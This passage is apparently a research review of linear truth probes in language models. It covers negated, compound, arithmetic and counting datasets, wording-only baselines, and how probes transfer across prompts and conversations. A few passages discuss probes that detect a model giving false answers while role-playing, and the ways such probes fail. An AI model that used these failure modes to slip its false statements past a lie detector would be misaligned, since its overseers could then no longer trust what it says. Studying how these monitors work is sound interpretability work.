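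Later datasets have included negations from the start. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) present three datasets in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, covering city locations, medical indications and word definitions. About half of the statements in each are negated. The city set has 3,626 affirmative statements and 3,626 negated ones. One false statement from the word set is "Towner is not a type of a resident."

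### The four forms of one fact

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested the two-dimensional account on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact appeared in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, and negated and false. The training data did not include the test facts in any form. This avoids a problem in Levinstein and Herrmann's second test, where the probes had trained on the affirmative versions of the test statements.

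At layer 14, a direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, computed from the sum of t_A and t_N, reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If the two are about equally long, the polarity-dependent part must be about 1.6 times as long as the general one:

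|t_P| / |t_G| = √[(1 + 0.415) / (1 − 0.415)] ≈ 1.56.

This matters for methods that learn from contrast pairs without truth labels. Vicidomini took the difference between the activations of each pair and computed the direction that accounts for most of these differences. When affirmative and negated pairs were mixed, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The formula predicts this, because the differences are ±2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative pairs and ±2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones, so the longer of t_G and t_P dominates. Mixing polarities helps a supervised probe, but it can lead an unsupervised one to t_P, which fails on negations.

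For this reason, among others, Vicidomini builds the basic contrast pairs by changing a content word, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet." Inserting "not" would mix a change in polarity into the difference between the two activations. It would also add a token, shifting every later word by one position, so less of what the sentences share would cancel out. Contrast-consistent search often uses negated pairs instead. Marks and Tegmark paired each city statement with its negation for this method, and in LLaMA-2-13B the resulting direction moved the model's answers much less than the difference of means from the same data (0.31 compared with 0.85 for false to true).

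### Two directions as a stage of processing

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfectly inverted on negated ones from layers 4 to 10, then recovered. Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions explained.

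| Layer | Polarity-dependent direction | General direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | declining | larger of the two |

Layer 12 is the layer Bürger and colleagues studied. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. This conclusion also fits the plots for LLaMA-2-13B, in which the affirmative and negated directions went from opposite to perpendicular to aligned. Even at layer 12, the two directions together explain only about two thirds of the variance, so the statements also differ in some other way related to truth.

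Poulis and colleagues say that the early probes mainly capture "sentence polarity". This is slightly misleading, because t_P separates sentences in which the city and country match from those in which they don't, rather than affirmative sentences from negated ones. A probe that detects this match will seem very accurate until it is tested on negated sentences.

For a dataset builder, the layer determines how much a shortage of negated statements matters. Suppose that the two directions are perpendicular and that the shares of variance are proportional to their squared lengths. A difference-of-means probe then ranks negated statements correctly on average only if

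1 − 2ν < |t_G|² / |t_P|².

At layer 7 the right-hand side is about 0.10/0.38, or 0.26, so at least 37 per cent of the training statements would have to be negated, while at layer 16 none would. These rough figures suggest that a balanced set is most useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which layer to use. Choosing the layer by accuracy on affirmative statements is risky, since Vicidomini chose layer 14 this way and found the affirmative direction inverted there.

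### Whether the model or the layer is to blame

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* offers another explanation for the failure on negations: weaker models do not represent truth consistently. For each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics, the researchers trained four kinds of probe on the affirmative statements and tested them on the negated ones. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
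|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the type of probe made almost no difference. The paper therefore disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion that the method was at fault and argues that simple probes find a truth direction when the model has a consistent one.

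But the researchers used only one layer of each model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. This was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 for its instruction-tuned version. Poulis and colleagues found the general and polarity-dependent directions about equally strong at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned version, so mixed results would be expected there. They also found consistently strong transfer among affirmative, negated and conjoined city statements in all four models, including Gemma-2-2b, which has only about 2 billion parameters. So model size can't be the whole explanation, though a newer small model may well be more capable than an older, larger one.

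The choice of layer can't be the whole explanation either. Levinstein and Herrmann used three layers from the last eighth of LLaMA-30B, and most of their probes still fell below chance. The general direction should dominate in those layers if the model worked like Llama-3.1-8B. Their model was older, their sentences were more varied and sometimes clumsy, and their probes used the last word instead of the full stop. No experiment in these studies varied just one of these factors.

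### Joining two statements

Marks and Tegmark also built two sets of 1,500 compound statements from their city data. The first joins two city statements in the form "It is the case both that ... and that ...", and the second uses "It is the case either that ... or that ...".

If half of the clauses were true, only a quarter of the "and" statements would be, because both clauses have to be true. To make half of the compound statements true, the builder needs a different probability p for each clause. With independent clauses,

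p² = 1/2, so p = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

An "or" statement is false only if both clauses are false. If each clause is true with probability q, then

(1 − q)² = 1/2, so q = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293.

These probabilities produce the following mixture.

| Clauses | Share of "and" set | Label | Share of "or" set | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 50.0% | True | 8.6% | True |
| One true, one false | 41.4% | False | 41.4% | True |
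| Both false | 8.6% | False | 50.0% | False |

Because Marks and Tegmark draw the clauses independently, the truth of one gives no information about the truth of the other. Each clause still gives a lot of information about the label. In the "and" set, the first clause has the same truth value as the whole statement when both clauses are true, and also whenever the first clause is false:

1/2 + (1 − 1/√2) ≈ 0.793.

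A probe that detected only whether the first clause was true would thus be 79 per cent accurate. So would a probe that detected only whether the second clause was true, which comes right before the full stop where researchers usually take the activation. The same holds for either clause in the "or" set. The baseline for accuracy on these sets should therefore be 79 per cent instead of 50.

No other sampling rule could stop a single clause from predicting the label better than chance. In a balanced "and" set, half of the statements contain at least one false clause, so the share with a false first clause and the share with a false second clause add up to at least one half. At least one clause is therefore false in a quarter or more of the statements, and that clause alone predicts the label at least 75 per cent of the time. A dataset builder could limit both clauses to 75 per cent accuracy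 by never joining two false statements, but the clauses would then be negatively correlated.

The "or" template is also ambiguous, because many English speakers take "either ... or" to mean that only one of the two is true. On that reading, the 8.6 per cent of statements with two true clauses (about 129 of the 1,500, or one in six of those labelled true) are false, but the dataset labels them true. Writing "at least one of the following is true" would avoid the ambiguity.

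### From single statements to compound ones

Marks and Tegmark report that true and false conjunctions separate in later layers of LLaMA-2-13B than simple city statements do. This would make sense if the model has to evaluate each clause before combining them. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single affirmative statements about cities generalised well to conjunctions at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

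*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tests both connectives on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained probes on all the single statements from the six topics, affirmative and negated, and tested them on compound statements made from the affirmative ones. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic. They did notably better on "and" than on "or" for animal classes, element symbols and Spanish words. The researchers suggest that disjunctions may be harder for the model to interpret.

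An AUROC above 0.5 is a lenient standard here, because a probe that detected the truth of only one clause would score 0.79. The facts in the compound statements also appear in the training data, so the test covers new sentence forms but not new facts.

Even a perfect AUROC would not show that the model represents the truth of the compound statement. Suppose a probe only counts how many of the two clauses are true, giving each statement a score of 0, 1 or 2. In the "and" set, true statements score 2 and false ones score 0 or 1. In the "or" set, true statements score 1 or 2 and false ones score 0. The probe has an AUROC of 1 on each set, although it ignores the difference between "and" and "or". Only the cut-off would have to differ, lying between 1 and 2 for the "and" set and between 0 and 1 for the "or" set.

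The weaker results for "or" are some evidence against pure addition, which should do about equally well on both sets. A more direct test would join a true clause and a false clause, once with "and" and once with "or". A probe that adds up the clauses would give both versions the same score, while one that tracks the truth of the whole statement would score the "or" version higher. The probe would have to be trained on single statements only, because the word "or" alone predicts the label in this test.

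## Number comparisons and arithmetic

A model can recognize that "The city of Baghdad is in China" is false only if it learned where Baghdad is from its training text. It can work out that "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" is false from the sentence itself, provided it can compare numbers. Some arithmetic statements can also be recalled. A model has surely seen "2 + 2 = 4" often enough to remember it, but few texts contain "(37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13", so it probably has to compute that one.

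A program can generate any number of statements about numbers, and the labels will be correct as long as the code is. These statements also allow a demanding transfer test. If a probe trained on them works on statements about cities, its success cannot come from having learned about particular cities and countries in training.

### Building the two comparison sets

Marks and Tegmark built two such sets, larger_than and smaller_than, with the numbers written as words:

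1. Take the 49 whole numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine.
2. Drop sixty, seventy, eighty and ninety, which leaves 45.
3. Pair each number with each of the 44 others, in both orders, for 45 × 44 = 1,980 pairs.
4. Put each pair into "x is larger than y" and label it true if x exceeds y.
5. Put the same pairs into "x is smaller than y", which reverses every label.

They don't say why they left out the multiples of ten. Perhaps they wanted every number to have the same two-part form.

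Marks and Tegmark used the narrow range to make truth easier to see in their plots. They found that LLaMA-13B represents the size of numbers along a line, but spaces them unevenly, with one and ten much further apart than fifty and sixty. When small numbers were included, the plots mostly showed how big the numbers were, and truth was hard to see.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found the same kind of spacing in newer models. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, logarithmic spacing explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in the distances between numbers, while even spacing explained only 14 to 32 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 1 to 99 is ln 99 ≈ 4.60 and the distance from 51 to 99 is ln (99/51) ≈ 0.66, so restricting the range to 51–99 removes about six sevenths of the spread in size.

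The range also makes a shortcut possible. In 1,620 of the 1,980 pairs, the two numbers have different tens words, such as "eighty" and "sixty", and those words alone show which number is larger. A model that compared only the tens words and guessed on the other 360 pairs would be right 91 per cent of the time.

### What the words give away

The first number alone is a good clue to the label. If r of the other numbers are smaller than x, then x begins r true statements and 44 − r false ones in larger_than. The best guess from x alone is right max(r, 44 − r) times. Adding this up for r from 0 to 44 gives

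22 + 2 × (23 + 24 + … + 44) = 22 + 1,474 = 1,496,

or 75.6 per cent of the 1,980 statements. The second number is an equally good clue.

The two numbers in a statement together determine whether it is true, so a classifier can learn a weight for each number from the labelled statements and compare the weights, without any prior knowledge of what the words mean. Garg trained classifiers on the wording alone, and they reached 99 per cent accuracy on held-out statements from larger_than and 97 per cent on smaller_than. A probe's score of 99 per cent within one of these sets is therefore no evidence that the language model compared the numbers.

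Choosing the pairs differently would not solve this. A builder could compare each number only with its close neighbours, so that most numbers come first in as many true statements as false ones. A classifier could then no longer predict the label from the first number alone, but it could still learn the order of the numbers.

Combining the two sets solves this problem, at least for linear probes. If an activation contained the two numbers and the word "larger" or "smaller", but nothing that depended on how they combine, a linear probe would add up a separate contribution from each part. Fifty-one and ninety-eight can form four statements, two true and two false, and each part occurs equally often in the true and false ones. The two true statements therefore have the same total score as the two false ones, so any cut-off misclassifies at least one of the four. Such a probe could classify at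 most 75 per cent of the combined set correctly. To do better, it needs something the model has computed from the whole comparison.

### Results on LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of both sets along the two directions in which they varied most. In LLaMA-2-7B, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated clearly in each set, but in opposite directions, so that true statements from larger_than lay on the same side as false ones from smaller_than. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated in the same direction in both sets.

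The opposite directions at 13B would be expected if the most prominent feature were "the first number is larger", which goes with truth in one set and falsehood in the other. Models do seem to represent this feature. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers was larger, with one of them in scientific notation, and trained linear classifiers to predict whether the first was larger. On seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the classifiers were 94 to 99 per cent accurate, although the models' own answers were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. In larger_than, a statement is true exactly when the first number is larger, so a probe trained on that set alone can fit the labels without detecting truth.

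The shared direction at 70B does not fully prevent this, since the probe trained only on larger_than still did little better than guessing on smaller_than. A probe trained on one-sided data may not learn the general truth direction, even when that direction is present in the activations and visible in a plot.

Training on both sets gave much better results. For the 13B and 70B models, every type of probe that Marks and Tegmark trained on the pair classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly. The difference-of-means probe scored 97 per cent on both models, while Garg's wording-only classifier scored 49 per cent on the same test. The number statements and the translations share almost no vocabulary, and only the translations depend on recalled facts, so this is some of the best evidence in the study for a general representation of truth. It isn't conclusive, because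 true translations are also much more probable text than false ones.

The intervention results are harder to explain. The table shows how the number directions scored on the same test of Spanish statements that Marks and Tegmark used for the city directions. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means a complete change in the model's answer.

| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
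|---|---|---|---|---|
| larger_than, difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Both sets, difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| larger_than, logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Both sets, logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

Adding smaller_than made little difference in the 70B model but greatly weakened the directions in the 13B model, even though it made the probes more accurate on the same Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

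The two-feature account that worked for negated cities makes this more puzzling. On that account, combining the sets should cancel only the part of the direction that reverses between "larger" and "smaller", which is unrelated to truth. Most of the effect at 13B would then have come from that part. The truth parts of the two sets may also differ in the smaller model, in which case the account is too simple.

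### Sums and counts

Comparing two numbers takes a single step. Poulis and colleagues wanted to know what happens to truth directions when a statement takes more work to evaluate, so they built three sets of equations and three sets of statements that require counting cities.

| Set | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | 1,000 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | 1,000 |
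| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. | 1,000 |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 2,000 |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 2,000 |
| Counting, six cities and two countries | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | 2,000 |

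Half of the statements in each set are true. For the equations, the program draws whole numbers between 0 and 100 and adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides them, using division only when the result is a whole number. To make a false equation, it shifts the correct answer up or down by 1 to 10, so that the error is not obvious.

The program takes five cities, picks a country, and counts how many of the cities are in it. A true statement gives this count and a false one gives another number. Poulis and colleagues balanced the set across the stated numbers, so the number alone should not predict the label. All the counting sets require the same knowledge of city locations as the simple statements, so a failure on them is unlikely to come from missing facts.

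When false answers are off by only a small amount, a model cannot reliably catch them with a rough estimate, but it can catch most of them by checking the last digit, which only a shift of exactly 10 preserves. If all shifts are equally likely, this check exposes 90 per cent of the false answers, and a model that did nothing else would classify 95 per cent of the one-step additions, subtractions and multiplications correctly. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) choose wrong calculator results with this check in mind. For 4 × 28 + 15, where the correct answer is 127, they can give the model 137, which has the right last digit, or 138, which does not. A dataset builder who wants the model to do the whole calculation could use shifts of 10 and 20.

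Unless the program rejects negative answers, a minus sign also identifies some division statements as false. For example, shifting the answer by −5 turns 12 / 6 = 2 into 12 / 6 = −3, but dividing one positive number by another never gives a negative answer.

### Why computed truth appears later

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the final full stop. The probes became almost perfect in the early to middle layers for simple, negated and conjoined city statements. They needed much later layers for equations, and their AUROC on one-step equations was still only about 0.65 at layer 12. They also needed late layers for counts over five or six cities, but only early layers for counts over two.

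In the exception, a statement such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" is true if both cities are in France, so the model can treat it like an "and" statement. Poulis and colleagues included this set to see whether models would use this shortcut. Truth appears in early layers, which suggests that they do.

The late appearance of arithmetic truth fits other findings about where models calculate. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) probed Gemma 2 2B's activations at the equals sign in sums such as 327 + 471. Their probes could read the digits of the two numbers at layer 5, but could read the first digit of the result with over 90 per cent accuracy only near the end of the model's 26 layers. An activation can use information from earlier tokens only if it is present at lower layers. If a model finishes a sum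 at the equals sign in layer 20, the full stop cannot use the result before layer 21. Each further operation that depends on the previous result needs more layers, and a small model has few of them.

Some models appear to check a sum before they have finished computing it. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traced how four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters detect errors in short word problems. The models relied on a few components in the lower and middle layers that check whether the numbers in the solution match on the surface, while most of the arithmetic took place in higher layers. Copying activations from higher layers into lower ones made the models much better at finding errors. A truth probe on a middle layer of such a model may therefore pick up the surface check, even if it does well on the test set.

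### From one-step sums to simple facts

At layer 25, the probe trained on one-step equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and conjoined city statements. Its training data included no statements about cities, so it must have learned something more general than arithmetic. The probe trained on two-step equations transferred only weakly.

Poulis and colleagues then put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. The average AUROC on the city statements rose to 1.0 for the one-step probe and 0.96 for the two-step probe. Other general questions about truth had the same effect. Replacing the question with a meaningless sentence did not improve transfer in this way, so the extra words alone cannot explain the increase.

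These higher figures are weaker evidence of a shared representation of truth than the original 0.96. At "Answer:", the model is about to output yes or no, and a probe can succeed by detecting which answer is coming. Such a signal can be very general. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) identified the main direction of variation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while the model supported or opposed statements on topics such as abortion. Scores along this direction correlated at 0.995 with scores along a direction for the truth of statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'", and the match was similarly close for equations such as "1+2=4". Under an instruction, the equations and the city statements may therefore share a signal for agreement, which covers opinions as well as facts. Without the question, the model has no answer to anticipate,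 so this explanation is weaker.

### Where the probes fail

The probe trained on one-step equations did much worse on two-step equations and worse still on three-step ones. Training on two-step equations did not help, as that probe stayed below 0.65 on three-step equations. With the question "Is the following correct?", even a probe trained and tested on three-step equations reached only 0.59.

Probes failed more abruptly on counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of about 1.0 on its own test statements but 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82 on lists of that length. Poulis and colleagues also tested lists of three and four, and found that nearly all of the drop came between two cities and three. They conclude that the obstacle is having to count, because the shortcut available with two cities no longer works with three. Probes on the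 other three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b, also transferred poorly to the harder counting sets.

The learned truth direction also explains far less of the variance in activations on these sets. At layer 25, it accounted for 17 per cent of the variance among simple city statements, but about 1 per cent for one-step equations and for counts over five cities, and 0.5 per cent for three-step equations. A probe trained on 700 equations can therefore easily fit something other than truth. The harder statements are also longer and contain more numbers, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

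### A limit of the representation or of the models?

These failures could mean that models don't represent truth in one common way once a statement needs several steps, or that small models can't work out whether the statement is true, in which case there is nothing for the probe to find. Poulis and colleagues favour the first explanation for counting, because a probe trained on lists of five cities reaches 0.82. But 0.82 is well short of 1.0, and they did not check how often the models themselves judged the statements correctly.

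Accuracy on other tests suggests that ability matters. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) reports how often models answer arithmetic questions about medical cases correctly:

| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 74% | 70% | 55% |
| Gemma | 79% | 72% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.5% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 96% | 94% | 93% |

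The two model families that Poulis and colleagues probed become less accurate as the number of steps grows, while a model that reasons before answering loses very little accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the operation. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), almost all models compared numbers perfectly, and models also did very well on addition, but those without extended reasoning did badly on multiplication and division. The equation sets mix all four operations, so separate results for each would show whether the probes fail on the same operations as the models.

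A third possibility is that the model has the necessary information in a form that a linear probe cannot use. In larger_than, the difference x − y is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, so a single cut-off separates them. An equation is true only when the difference between the stated and correct answers is zero. If the model represents only this difference, false statements lie on both sides of the true ones, and no single cut-off separates them. The same applies to stated counts, which can be too high or too low.

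Some evidence on counting fits this explanation. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) finds that a linear readout can recover the running count at every depth tested in six open-weight models. So a model may well have both the correct count and the stated one without representing whether they match. Poulis and colleagues say they cannot rule out a non-linear representation. Researchers could search for one with a non-linear probe, but if the probe succeeded, it might be making the comparison itself rather than reading it from the model.

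Whichever explanation is right, the boundary at three cities probably won't hold for much stronger models. A truth probe usually reads a statement that the model has processed without writing out any steps, and newer models can do much more under that restriction. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent of a set of fairly easy competition maths problems this way. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take people, and finds that the length models can manage without written steps doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a much larger one.

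Claude Opus 4.5 also improved to 51 per cent when the prompt included filler, such as a row of numbers, before the answer. The extra tokens seem to let the model calculate more. A dataset builder could try the same with computed statements by adding neutral text after the full stop and probing the end of that text.

A more direct test would be to ask each model whether every statement is true, then train and test the probe only on the statements that model judges correctly. If the probe still failed, the model's lack of ability would be a poor explanation. The question has to be about the statement itself, because whether a model uses a wrong answer doesn't reliably show whether it recognises the error. Kawada and Kellis found that on logic problems, models went on to use 93 to 100 per cent of the suggested answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

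## One fixed wording or many varied ones

Programs generate the equations, number comparisons and city statements by filling a fixed sentence frame. Two affirmative statements in Marks and Tegmark's city set can differ only in the city and the country. Length, grammar and tone hardly vary, so truth accounts for a large share of the remaining differences between activations. But the probe may learn only how the model represents truth in that one frame. A direction that works for "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" may not work for "Iraq is home to Baghdad", or for an answer in a chat.

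Varied wording makes a probe less dependent on any one sentence pattern, but it makes truth harder to pick out because the activations also vary with length, grammar and tone. The wording can also predict the label if the true statements tend to be longer or more carefully phrased than the false ones. A single template largely prevents this. With varied wording, the builder has to write both a true and a false version of the fact for each wording.

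### What the words alone give away

The wording-only floor measures how well a statement's wording alone predicts its label. Garg represented each statement by its words, pairs of neighbouring words and runs of two to four characters. He trained several kinds of classifier on these features and kept whichever did best on a validation set. The classifiers were not pretrained, so they had no information about where Baghdad is unless a training statement included it.

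When the training and test statements came from the same set, the floor was near 50 per cent for most of the 11 sets. For example, it was 45 per cent for negated city statements, 56 per cent for city statements joined with "and", and 53 per cent for those joined with "or". The floor for number comparisons was much higher, at almost 100 per cent. A collection of freely worded claims with human labels had a floor of 62 per cent, with a confidence interval from 59 to 65, so the wording of those claims partly predicts their labels.

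The floor is more useful in transfer tests, where the classifier is trained on one set and tested on another without retraining. The table compares the floor with Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes on LLaMA-2.

| Training data | Test data | Wording-only floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number sets | Spanish words | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish words | 50% | 96% | 99% |
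| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

Garg expresses a probe's result as a share of the room above the floor:

(probe − floor) / (1 − floor).

For the first row this is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94, and for the second it is 0.92 and 0.98.

A classifier that had learned nothing would also score about 50 per cent in the other two rows. The score of 0 arises because the rules learned from the "larger than" set, such as the one about statements beginning with "ninety-eight", all reverse in the "smaller than" set. A classifier with accuracy a on the first set therefore has accuracy 1 − a on the second, so 99 per cent becomes about 1 per cent.

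The selected classifier, made of small decision trees, scored as low as 35 per cent on the negated statements because it had memorised some city–country pairs instead of learning a rule. Every pair in the negated set also appears in the affirmative set with the opposite label, and the word "not" did not change the classifier's answers. If it treated both versions of a pair alike, it must have labelled about 65 per cent of the affirmative statements correctly. A linear classifier, which memorised less, scored 47 per cent on the negated set.

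Garg does not calculate the share for these two rows, because the formula makes no sense with a floor far below chance, but the floors still help in interpreting a failed transfer. The 13B probe's 7 per cent does not show that the model lacks a general representation of truth, because the probe could have learned a cue that works in the training set and reverses in the test set. It could have picked up that cue from almost any representation of the numbers. The 70B probe's 55 per cent is close to chance but far above the floor, so that probe did not simply carry over the reversed cue. On negated cities, the 70B probe's 37 per cent almost matches the floor. This doesn't prove that the probe memorised pairs, since a probe that used a feature for how strongly two names are associated would fail in the same way.

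Memorisation can also make a transfer test too easy. If the test set repeats the training facts with the same labels, as paraphrases would, a probe that has memorised those facts can score well and appear to handle new wording. A fair test of new wording therefore needs new facts too.

### Making statements look unfamiliar

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* relates a probe's AUROC to how familiar the text looks. It uses Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three sets of questions with candidate answers (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA), and alters the text in five ways.

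| Change | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Typos | One to five random character edits |
| Punctuation | A stray mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters |
| Word order | Clauses rearranged to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* |
| Translation | Machine translation into French and Spanish |
| Negation | Automatic negation, with the label reversed |

They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and three methods: a linear probe, a small neural network, and asking the model itself after showing it six examples. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the unaltered true/false statements, and AUROC fell as average perplexity rose. The slope was −0.46 for the linear probe, −0.43 for the neural network and −0.64 for asking the model. The neural network's slope was steeper on OpenBookQA (−0.77) and MMLU (−1.76). AUROC also fell on the MMLU questions that the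 model answered correctly in a standard test, so ignorance of the facts does not explain the drop well.

These slopes are hard to convert into the size of a drop. The paper calls them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor cannot go below −1, and the one for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU is −5.30. On the true/false statements, the slope is steeper for Llama 3.2 1B than for the 8B model (−0.71 compared with −0.43), although the smaller model starts at an AUROC of only 0.59 and has little room to fall. Larger models also tend to assign lower perplexity to any text, and the same drop in AUROC over a narrower range of perplexity gives a steeper slope, so the conclusion that the 70B model is the least robust needs some caution.

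The researchers trained a new probe on each altered version, so the wording of the training and test statements always matched. A low score therefore means that the altered text produces less separable activations, not that a probe failed to transfer. Retraining explains why negation barely lowered scores here, while Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, trained on affirmative statements, mostly fell below chance on negated ones. Translation reduced AUROC without raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity as measured by perplexity can't be the only cause of lower scores.

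The drops may be exaggerated because the researchers chose the layer using the unaltered text, and another layer might have suited the altered text better. A typo can also change what a statement claims, as when one wrong letter turns "Iran" into "Iraq". Even so, the results are a reason to vary wording only among natural phrasings, because garbled text may lower the score any probe can reach.

The researchers left out natural paraphrases because they are difficult to generate automatically without changing the meaning. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) includes them, but it tests models that had been fine-tuned on wrong answers. A direction for honesty had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on TruthfulQA questions in their original wording, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions. Swapping single words lowered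 the AUROC about as much as restructuring the sentence or translating it into another language and back, which suggests that the direction depended on the exact questions. But the fine-tuning may have created this dependence, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary truth probes.

### From statements to questions and conversations

Putting a statement inside a question or chat changes the wording and also gives the model a task. Poulis and colleagues placed simple, negated and conjoined city statements between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:", and the resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. Probes trained on bare simple or negated statements also did much worse on the question version at some layers. Yet differently worded questions produced closely aligned directions, so the choice of words seems to matter less than whether the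 model has to judge the statement. The results were similar when the prompt ended in a full stop instead of a colon, so the last token does not explain the difference.

Von Klinski and colleagues found that a chat version of the city and Spanish probe did much better on role-play than the original, which was trained on bare statements. When Llama 3.3 70B gave true answers as an ordinary assistant and false ones while playing characters, the bare-statement probe had an AUROC of 0.628 and the chat probe 0.899. When the model gave both true and false answers under the character's instruction, the bare-statement probe scored 0.607, again far below the chat probe. However, the chat probe also takes its activation from a different position, the marker that ends the assistant's turn. Changing only the reading position gave a score of 0.900, so the chat wording itself may have contributed little.

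The position of the statement also matters. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements into three kinds of short conversation that end with the statement, then made longer versions in which unrelated small talk follows it. They used two models with 8 billion parameters each and always tested on a topic absent from the training data.

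Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to the short conversations but poorly to the longer ones. Training on a short conversation did not fix this. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation separately for each format and topic, so a shifted cut-off cannot explain the failure. The subtraction also means their accuracies would be hard to reproduce in practice, where there may be only one conversation and so no average to subtract.

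Accuracy on the longer conversations rose considerably when every conversation, in training and testing, ended with a fixed phrase asking the model whether it contained a lie. Accuracy dropped slightly in some transfers between short formats. A phrase asking the model to count letters helped less but was still better than no phrase, so some of the benefit must come from giving every text the same ending, which is where the probe reads the activation. A builder can add a fixed ending to any varied dataset and keep part of the advantage of a fixed template.

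*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) finds that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. This happens even when the model only replays a script that another model wrote. To prepare a probe for such changes, the training data would need to include the preceding conversation, not just more paraphrases of isolated statements.

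### Training on more than forty datasets

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) is the largest test of variety, with 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, including question answering, summarising and turning data into text. The researchers trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on the other eight, from the remaining three tasks. For comparison, they also trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, a common choice at the time. The accuracies are for LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

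| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets | 54% | 51% |
| 41 datasets | The same eight datasets | 69% | 70% |

Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65 per cent on the eight datasets. The difference-of-means probe did better on Mistral-7B, at 77 per cent.

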